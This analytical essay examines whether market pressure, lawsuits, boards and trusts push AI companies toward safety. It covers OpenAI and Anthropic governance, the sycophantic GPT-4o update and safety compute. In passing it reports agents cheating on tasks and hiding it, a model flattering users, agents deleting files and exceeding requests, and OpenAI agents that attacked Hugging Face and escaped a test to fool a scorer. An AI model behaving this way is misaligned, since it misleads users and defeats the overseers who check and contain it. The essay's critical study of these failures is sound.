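The two companies whose agents cheat least sell the most to businesses. This could be because buyers value honesty, but the two also make some of the most capable models, and Menlo's own explanation is that "money follows capability". xAI's growth counts against the idea that buyers punish cheating. Its share of paying businesses rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, the fastest growth in Kharazian's data, although its agent cheated in half of its runs.

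Nobody buying in October had seen these scores, so buyers could only have been reacting to their own experience. Scores can also differ more within a company than between companies. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. The small gap between OpenAI and Anthropic may be partly chance, since the plausible range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, is 1.2% to 7.8%.

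Gray Swan has conflicts of interest in this ranking. Its co-founder Zico Kolter also chairs the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI's models took the top four places. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers. It pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, which helps, but a second laboratory should repeat the ranking before anyone relies on it.

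A buyer who wants a safe model must also decide which kind of safety matters. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads. A company whose agents read email from strangers might sensibly choose a model that cheats more often but is harder to hijack.

Businesses spend most where they can check the results. Menlo found that coding tools and chatbots account for 76% of the market for AI applications, and cited verifiable results as one reason. Engineering teams were responsible for 72% of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department. A programmer can run code and see whether it works, so an AI company has a strong incentive to fix bugs that stop the code from running, but a weaker one to fix a hidden shortcut that passes all the tests.

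Companies that reduce their models' cheating for commercial reasons may also make more dangerous failures less likely. Faisal reports an August finding by Anthropic that models which learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to fool an automatic scorer. But a developer might instead train its models to cheat less visibly, which would please customers just as much.

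Purchase data can't show why a business chose one model over another, and price may matter more than safety or capability. Kharazian found that the average price of using a model fell 21% in a month. Some large customers want fewer restrictions, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

### When users preferred a less safe model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

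OpenAI trains a model by having it write answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial individually. OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also thinks users' ratings probably added to the flattery, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

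The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users seeking help with something harmful. None measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

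The only warning came from the expert testers who talk to each model before release. Some told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results than to this vague unease, and released the update because users in the trial had liked it. It later described the decision as "the wrong call".

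The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Nothing in this account suggests that OpenAI knew the update was dangerous and released it for the money. The account is OpenAI's own and may be generous to the company, but in it OpenAI admits the most damaging point, that it followed a measure of what users like over the judgment of the people whose job was to notice problems. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is a better goal, but a person can be satisfied for years with a chatbot that always takes their side.

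OpenAI corrected the mistake within days because the flattery was so obvious. A slightly less flattering model would have passed the same tests and pleased the same users, and it might have stayed in use. OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery and to block a release over bad behaviour even when user trials look good. Keeping that promise will hurt OpenAI commercially only when a popular model fails the test.

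### Lawsuits over vulnerable users

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They alleged that months of conversations with GPT-4o had deepened their son's isolation and helped him plan his death, and they blamed GPT-4o's design and OpenAI's rush to release it in May 2024. The flattering update came two weeks after he died, so it cannot have been the cause. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help and that he had broken its terms of use. Seven more lawsuits with similar claims about GPT-4o followed in California in November 2025.

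These cases create the kind of liability that Tsoy expects to make a difference. A teenager using ChatGPT at home deals with OpenAI directly, without an intermediary such as a travel agency that was already paying for the harm. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. The timing suggests that the lawsuit influenced the decision, although the publicity about their son's death would have been a strong reason on its own.

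### What advertising and companions reward

How a company makes money from a chatbot affects whether it wants people to use it for longer. Suppose, for illustration, that an hour of conversation costs the company 10 cents in compute. If a subscriber who pays a flat $20 a month talks for an extra hour, the company's profit falls by 10 cents. If the company shows advertisements that earn 15 cents an hour, the same extra hour raises its profit by 5 cents.

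When OpenAI announced advertisements in January 2026, it said that it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent. That may well be true of its stated goals, but its account of the GPT-4o update lists "usage patterns" among the things it compares when it tries a new model on users. A company that keeps choosing the version people use more will gradually make its chatbot harder to stop using, even if nobody there wants that.

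Companies that sell subscriptions benefit from emotional attachment, because attached users are less likely to cancel. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected to losing a model they found warmer, and some compared it to losing a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. This was not the sycophantic version it had withdrawn in April, and the subscribers were adults asking for a product they liked. Still, the reaction showed that withdrawing a model people depended on was commercially difficult.

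xAI went further in July 2025 by adding companions to Grok, including a flirtatious animated character, for paying subscribers. For a product like this, success and harm are hard to tell apart. A user who talks to a companion every evening could be a lonely person who feels better or one who has stopped seeing friends, and the company's usage figures look the same in both cases.

Outsiders have begun to test AI models for sycophancy and for dark patterns, meaning manipulative tactics that steer people against their own interests. Gray Swan gives Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen a score of 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns. Businesses may use such scores when choosing a chatbot for their customers, but people who enjoy being flattered are less likely to look them up.

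### Which harms can the market correct?

Market pressure reduces a harm most effectively when buyers notice the harm and the company pays for it before most of the revenue comes in.

| Harm | Does the buyer notice? | Does the company pay? | When does the cost arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a business's customers wrong answers | Usually, through complaints | Yes, in lost sales | Within weeks |
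| An agent cheats and hides it | Sometimes | Partly | Often after the buyer has paid |
| A chatbot flatters a vulnerable person | Rarely, and may enjoy it | If a family sues | Months or years later |
| An agent attacks an outside organisation | Not necessarily | If the victim or a government acts | Months later |
| Humans lose control of AI | Possibly too late | Only a small share of the loss | After years of revenue |

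Complaints about AI agents fit this pattern. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collected 3,607 unverified user reports of misbehaviour. About 43% involved agents doing more than the user had asked for, and 17% involved destructive actions such as deleting files. Only 15 reports, or 0.4%, described backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system. This may be because backdoors are rare or because users don't notice them.

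By 20 November 2026, California had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack that July, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. Four months is quick for a lawsuit. The Raines sued 15 months after OpenAI released GPT-4o, and a court may take years to decide a case.

If a company is growing quickly, a penalty for harm takes a smaller share of its revenue the later it comes. A $100 million penalty would have taken 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 but only 0.6% a year later. A company that expects to keep growing like this can treat a future lawsuit as a minor expense, and releasing the product early may contribute to that growth.

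Public tests can help buyers notice hidden cheating, and courts can make a company pay for harm to people who never bought anything from it. Neither helps much against a loss of control, because a company can't compensate people for a catastrophe that kills them. To affect the company's decision, a requirement has to apply before the catastrophe, such as a test the company must pass before training a stronger model or the collateral that Tan proposes.

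## Can a board, foundation or trust hold a company to its mission?

A requirement that applies before a catastrophe can also come from inside a company. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation with a duty to the mission can dismiss every director. At Anthropic, a trust can dismiss a majority of them. To stop a profitable but dangerous release, the people who run the foundation or trust would need the legal power to do so and the courage to use it, and the company's staff would have to accept the decision.

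### What the law requires of a public benefit corporation

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors have more freedom to be careful than directors of ordinary companies. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, explained the difference to Ortutay using Musk's takeover of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum, they would have breached their duties by refusing his offer, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

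Delaware law, which governs both companies, requires these directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share sale, states the company's purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

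The law does not specify how much weight each interest should get. Suppose a new model would earn $2 billion next quarter, and some of the company's safety researchers want two more months to test it. The directors could say that they balanced the three interests whether they release the model or hold it back. A court will uphold either decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a choice that a sensible person could approve of. Since 2020, the law has also provided that owning shares does not by itself give directors a conflict of interest when they balance these interests.

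To sue over a neglected mission, shareholders must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Two percent of Anthropic would be worth more than $20 billion, so the $2 million threshold is the one that matters. Many of its employees probably own that much, so a worried employee could in theory take the directors to court. But the employee would have to show that the directors had barely tried to balance the interests, and winning might lower the value of the employee's own shares.

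Nobody knows how courts would apply these rules to a company like Anthropic. The publicly traded public benefit corporations that Ortutay mentions, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller, and none makes a product that its founders think could cause a global catastrophe.

### How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and lost

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had complete legal control of the for-profit company that OpenAI had created to pay for compute. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat or vote. OpenAI had warned investors that it would be wise to think of their money as something like a donation.

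Three of the board's six members, Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Sutskever, ran the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer website Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, who studies AI policy at Georgetown University. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day.

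Investors and senior staff spent the weekend trying to get Altman reinstated. When executives warned that the company might collapse, Toner replied that this could be consistent with OpenAI's mission. Her view had some legal basis, since the board's duty was to humanity and not to the company's survival. Sutskever testified in 2025 that the directors also talked to Anthropic about a merger.

On Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Altman and Brockman there unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, three days after voting to dismiss Altman. The board could have kept legal control of OpenAI but lost most of its employees. The threat was credible because Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's compute and had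 a licence to its technology.

The staff also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. Without Altman, the sale might not have gone ahead.

Late on Tuesday, the fifth day, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined as a member. The employee share sale went ahead a few months later.

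It is unclear whether the board dismissed Altman to make OpenAI safer. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, led to the dismissal (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The new board commissioned that review and published only a summary. Toner later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Sutskever testified that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other.

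These accounts are compatible. Part-time directors depend on managers for information, so a board that doesn't trust its chief executive can't know whether the company's models are safe, even if no particular model worries it.

The episode is strong evidence that legal control is not enough when most of the staff can leave together for a rival with plenty of chips. It is weaker evidence that the share sale decided the outcome, because many employees were loyal to Altman and others thought the directors had behaved incompetently. The directors' refusal to explain themselves made that second view easier to hold. A board that could point to a specific, frightening test result might have kept more staff on its side. In 2024 Toner and McCauley concluded publicly that AI companies cannot reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit. They were hardly neutral, having just lost this fight,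 but few other people had tried to hold an AI company to its mission from its board.

### What the OpenAI Foundation can do now

OpenAI's first plan for restructuring, in December 2024, would have left the nonprofit rich but without control of the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, spent months negotiating with the company, and in May 2025 it agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that his office had secured concessions to protect the charity's assets and prioritise safety (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants.

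Besides its power over the company's directors, the Foundation has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a model's release even if the model meets all of OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Normally, an internal group of OpenAI staff assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. If he or his designee approves a release, it goes ahead unless the committee steps in. To step in, its members have to learn about a problem in time, understand it, and be confident enough to overrule people who work on the models every day. Not For Private Gain has questioned whether a few part-time directors can do that.

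The two boards also have mostly the same members, with nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sitting on both. If the committee halted a release and the dispute went to the full Foundation board, most of the voters would also be directors of the company seeking to release the model. On safety and security questions, they must consider only the mission when acting on either board. This rule offers real protection, but outsiders can't see a director's reasons. Aprill said that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

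The two who serve only on the Foundation's board are Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. Christiano once led OpenAI's research on making language models do what people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the same problem, and worked on AI safety for the US government. He can attend meetings of the company's board as an observer but cannot vote.

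### The critics' report on OpenAI's first year

In October 2026, on the first anniversary of OpenAI's agreement with California, critics of the company published the *OpenAI Report Card*. They judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". The agreement gave the Foundation a year to add one director from outside the company's board, and the Foundation appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. The critics suspect the appointment was a publicity move because it came during the uproar over the attack on Hugging Face. Two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards in July.

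The critics' most serious evidence is the directors' own financial interests. About two months after signing the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares. Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, one of OpenAI's business partners. Altman has more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. A director with such investments benefits when OpenAI grows, even without owning OpenAI shares.

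OpenAI's best defence is that the Foundation has more power over the company than the nonprofit would have had under the first plan. California can enforce the agreement in court, and Kolter says the company did not resist the two delays his committee requested. Sharing directors also has an advantage, because they know the company's plans in detail. A separate board that met a few times a year might hear about a dangerous model too late.

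The critics go too far when they write that a year of OpenAI's behaviour has "proven the point" that it would not put its mission ahead of profit. They show that directors have large conflicts of interest, but they don't identify a safety measure that the Foundation rejected because of its cost. But there is also no known case of the Foundation stopping something the company was determined to do. The two delays come closest, though they don't show what would happen if the company refused.

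This is more likely to matter if OpenAI sells shares. It filed preliminary papers for a share sale in June 2026 but has since postponed it. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because the company's structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price. Both states elect their attorneys general, so the Foundation's power depends partly on who wins those elections.

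### Why Musk's lawsuit did not settle the question

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission himself. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Brockman, alleging that they had taken his donations for a charity and turned the charity into a business. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, so the case did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

Musk sued about five years after OpenAI announced its for-profit arm. Deadlines for lawsuits work poorly when a company drifts away from its mission over many years. After the first small step, a plaintiff can show little harm, and by the time the harm is obvious, the deadline may have passed. Deadlines still make sense in general, because memories fade and people make plans that rely on the existing arrangement.

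The lawsuit made a good deal of evidence public, including Kolter's testimony and the list of Altman's investments. But it took a billionaire with a competing AI company to bring the case, and enforcing the mission can't depend on someone like that being willing to sue.

### Who controls Anthropic

No charity controls Anthropic, so no attorney general has the role there that California's has at OpenAI. Five classes of shares split control between the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes these classes and the company's filing.

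| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through one jointly owned share | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
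| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

General matters include electing the three directors the trust does not choose. The public can therefore buy shares entitled to most of Anthropic's future profits but cannot outvote the founders on any matter.

Class F also lets the founders keep control while donating their shares. Each has pledged to donate 80% of their stake, and under an ordinary structure their votes would go with the shares. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98% and keep the same say over the Class F vote.

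If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to cast that vote, it is split in the same proportions as the votes of the public's shares. A serious disagreement among the founders about safety could therefore leave the decision to investors. Class F disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant in October 2026. Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) says that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, called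 the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. None of the four trustees became known for work on AI safety, which supports his view. They could consult specialists, but they would have to know when to do so, and Anthropic's own managers are the obvious people to tell them.

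Accounts differ on the trust's power over releases. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions, and Tangermann's *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (2026) reports that it can delay or stop a model. But Tangermann also quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who said the trust and its trustees have no authority over day-to-day decisions.

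Chaudhry's description fits Anthropic's own documents better. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It expected the trustees to concentrate on extreme risks, for example by making sure that leaders have reasons to test future models carefully instead of rushing to be first. The cover page of the share filing mentions only the power to elect and remove directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) adds a right to advance notice of certain important board actions, but this right does not let the trust veto them. The full trust agreement is secret, so it could contain other powers.

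### If the trust wanted to delay a release

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described a possible fight over delaying a model's release in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). In his hypothetical, Anthropic's managers want to release a powerful new model next week, but the trustees want two more months of tests. All seven founders and most of the staff think the model is safe.

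1. **The trustees ask for a delay.** If the trust has no secret veto, the managers can say no. Frazier found nothing in the filing that explicitly requires them even to refer such a decision to the board. The founders prevail.
2. **The board votes.** The trust's four directors can outvote the other three, but only if all four agree with the trustees, and each of them has to use their own judgment. In early October 2026 one of the four seats was vacant, and under the rules at the time the chief executive broke ties. A vote of three against three would have let Amodei decide. With every seat filled and all four agreed, the trust prevails.
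3. **The trust replaces directors who disagree.** It can do this without the founders' consent, so it prevails, though the model may be on sale before the new directors arrive.
4. **The new board orders the delay.** If Amodei refuses, the directors can dismiss him, as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. On paper, the trust prevails again.
5. **The founders move to dissolve the trust.** They need all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders. A single founder who sides with the trustees can save the trust. In this case all seven are united, and if enough shareholders support them, the founders prevail.

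The filing's treatment of employees affects whether the founders could dissolve the trust alone. They could if their 50.1% counted towards the shareholder majority. Tallarita and Mowshowitz both describe the founders as acting with employees, which suggests that the founders need staff votes. Dissolving the trust may be one of the "limited matters" on which Class E shares can vote.

The trustees might still get much of the delay they want, because a listed company usually needs weeks to organise a shareholder vote and the board could hold back the model in the meantime. Dissolving the trust over a safety dispute would also be very embarrassing for a company that promotes itself as safe, and it might prompt regulators to intervene. But the trustees know they could lose all their power by pushing too hard, so they may give way in disputes they would have won.

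Before the share sale, a large enough majority of investors could end Anthropic's trust. A paper by two Harvard scholars, Fried and Reiter, which Fortune described in June, treated this as the key difference from OpenAI and judged Anthropic's model the better one. The power to end the trust is useful if trustees are ruining the company for no good reason, but dangerous if they have a good reason and investors object. The new rule gives each founder a veto over dissolution, which protects the trust from impatient investors but not from the founders and staff if they are united.

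A united staff may not need a vote. If most of Anthropic's researchers threatened to leave, the trustees would face the same choice OpenAI's directors faced in 2023, and some rival would certainly have the chips to employ the researchers. But staff who shared the trustees' worries could use the same threat against the founders.

### Does owning shares change what the staff want?

The listing made Anthropic's staff rich. NPR reports that its 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares. That averages about $44 million each, or about $17 million for each of the other employees if the total includes the seven founders, whose stakes are worth more than $20 billion apiece. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading.

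Tallarita argues that these fortunes could affect how employees think about safety. If a delay hurts profits, the share price will fall and investors will have reason to complain. An employee with $44 million in shares would lose $4.4 million on paper if the price fell by 10%. Tallarita worries that founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". This could happen without anyone being cynical, because people with a strong financial reason to believe that a model is safe will tend to find the evidence for its safety more convincing.

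The effect may not be so simple. Someone who already has $44 million may not care much about the next $4 million, and can afford to resign. An employee who thinks a catastrophe is likely has a reason to be careful that no share price could outweigh. The founders would still have billions after giving away 80% of their stakes, so probably none of them needs to release a model early for the money, though they might do it to stay ahead of OpenAI.

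Amodei answered such worries on the day of the listing. He promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control, and said, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure." He added that the share sale had strengthened the company's resolve by making it financially stronger. More cash makes a delay easier to afford, but Tallarita's point concerned disagreements between trustees and founders over whether a model is safe. Amodei could sincerely believe that a dangerous model was safe and overrule trustees who correctly thought otherwise, without breaking his promise.

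OpenAI's staff are in a similar position. In October 2025 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. If the Foundation dismissed Altman to protect the mission, it would be asking staff to accept the decision when they have far more to lose than they did in 2023.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

DeepMind's founders also wanted protection from their parent company's commercial interests, but never got it. When Google bought the laboratory in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board. DeepMind then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, possibly one modeled on a nonprofit, arguing that a single company should not control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report that May, and merged the laboratory with Google Brain in 2023. A parent company that provides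 all the funding has little reason to give up control, and DeepMind had no attorney general to negotiate on its behalf.

Alphabet is an ordinary corporation, so it offers a rough comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a study for the AI Now Institute, concludes that all three companies ultimately resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest". "Any" is too strong if OpenAI's safety committee did get two models delayed. Still, all three have kept building and selling more powerful models at about the same pace, which would be surprising if their legal structures made a large difference.

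xAI shows how easily a company can give up its legal commitment to the public. Musk set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a public benefit corporation. By May 2024 xAI had dropped the status, a few months after Musk had first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. It made no announcement, and the change became widely known only when the news channel CNBC reported it in August 2025.

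## How much staff, computing and testing time has safety work received?

Whatever a company's legal structure, its managers regularly decide who gets chips, whom to hire and how long to test a model before selling it. These decisions are better evidence of priorities than a mission statement, because product teams and capability researchers could have used the resources given to safety. The evidence is still imperfect, since a small team with a good idea may achieve more than a large one, and companies decide for themselves which work to call safety.

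### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways to control superintelligence. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike called this "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

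The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that nobody told the team how OpenAI would spread the promised compute over the four years. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for the first three years and most of the total in the fourth.

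An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that by July 2023 OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year, and then used 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth. The table shows what share of each year's compute would have gone to controlling superintelligence.

| Meaning of the promise | First year | Second year | Third year | Fourth year |
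|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

By the fourth year the share is below 3% in every case, and it would be smaller if OpenAI's compute grew faster.

About half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between. These people said OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. The team still published experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

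In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was closing the team and moving them to other work. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Altman and Brockman thanked him and agreed that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work". They wanted more testing of models under development and less theorising about how to make future ones safe. This is a real disagreement about research methods, but it does not explain why the team did not get its compute.

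The promise protected very little if OpenAI could keep it while refusing the team's requests for ten months. OpenAI could argue that it has not broken the promise, because the four years don't end until July 2027. It could also count compute that other researchers used, because it had said that it expected many teams to contribute.

It is less clear that products were the reason for the refusals. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and the team lost its most influential advocate. This suggests that office politics played a part. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. Chips were scarce throughout OpenAI at the time, and that November it stopped accepting new paying subscribers to ChatGPT for about a month because it could not keep up with demand. The shortage therefore affected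 customers too, though OpenAI had publicly promised a share of its compute only to the safety team.

### What are the figures now?

The most useful recent figure is still Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026. Customers also use some of the company's compute, so safety's share of the total was probably slightly below the 5% that Gan assumed. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on research computing in the first half of the year. If that week was typical, about $580 million of this went to safety research, over four times as much as donors ever gave OpenAI in cash.

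The amount a company spends on safety matters more than the share if researchers can discover a method once and then use it on every model. In that case, $580 million may buy a lot of progress even if capability research gets 15 times as much. But if each more powerful model brings new dangers, safety research has to keep up with capability research, and 6% looks much worse.

Published papers are a poor guide to how much companies spend on safety. Companies have commercial reasons to keep capability research secret and to publish safety research, so safety's share of their papers could rise while its share of their spending fell.

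Staff numbers are also hard to interpret, because companies can rename and merge teams. Leike said in 2023 that most of OpenAI's existing alignment team had joined Superalignment, according to AIwire. Creating the team therefore added fewer researchers than the announcement suggested, and closing it did not by itself remove 25 researchers. Departures are clearer evidence of lost staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, estimated in August 2024 that about half of the company's 30 or so AGI safety researchers had left.

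xAI may devote few resources to safety. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at the company. Seven experts graded AI companies for the index, which is published by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. xAI did not return the institute's questionnaire, so it may have safety researchers whom outsiders don't know about. But a company with a substantial safety team would have good reason to mention it. SpaceX can easily afford to fund a safety team at xAI, so if xAI has none, lack of money isn't the reason.

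The experts gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and gave xAI an F. No company got more than a D+ for its work on existential risks. These grades cover policies, tests and published research as well as staff, so they don't show how much more the companies would have to spend to meet the experts' standards.

### How long do companies test a model before releasing it?

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, released it in March 2023, and said it had spent six months making the model safer. The Washington Post reported that staff squeezed the main safety tests for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into about a week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. A spokesperson said the company had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to test o3, a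 model that works through problems step by step.

These periods are not quite comparable. The six months for GPT-4 included retraining the model to behave better, and OpenAI had to invent many of its tests during that time. By 2025 it already had tests and experience with similar models. It told the Financial Times that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

Automation can save time. If a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, fifty people who each hold 100 conversations a day would need 20 days, on average, to see it. A program that runs a million conversations overnight would produce it about ten times. But the developer learns of the fault only if the program can detect it, and nobody can write a test for a danger they have not thought of. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only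 two months into testing. In 2025, the flattering version of GPT-4o did well on OpenAI's standard tests, although a few human testers felt that something was off.

To show that its faster testing is not simply rushed, a company could run its current tests on an old model whose faults took months to find, and publish how many of those faults the tests found. It could also publish the number of serious faults that users found after each release. If that number stayed low as testing got shorter, the company's explanation would be convincing.

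If managers choose a launch date first and testers get whatever time is left, a short test mostly reflects the schedule. Testing is more reassuring when testers can ask for another month and sometimes get it. The company should also test the version it intends to sell. A former OpenAI employee criticised the company for testing earlier versions of its models, although OpenAI told the Financial Times that these were "basically identical" to the final ones.

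David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026 after three and a half years, wrote that the company was not taking the care he thought necessary because it "sprints from one launch to the next". He had helped draft its Preparedness Framework and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). That is an average of one launch every three and a half months. If OpenAI had tested each model for six months, it would usually have been testing two at once.

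Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation, and calls for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). His reason is that OpenAI's iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures" that get bigger as models become more capable (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*).

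Longer testing would not have prevented every such failure. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test, so extending it without better containment would have given them more time to escape. In that case, Robinson's layers of backup would have helped more than delaying the launch.

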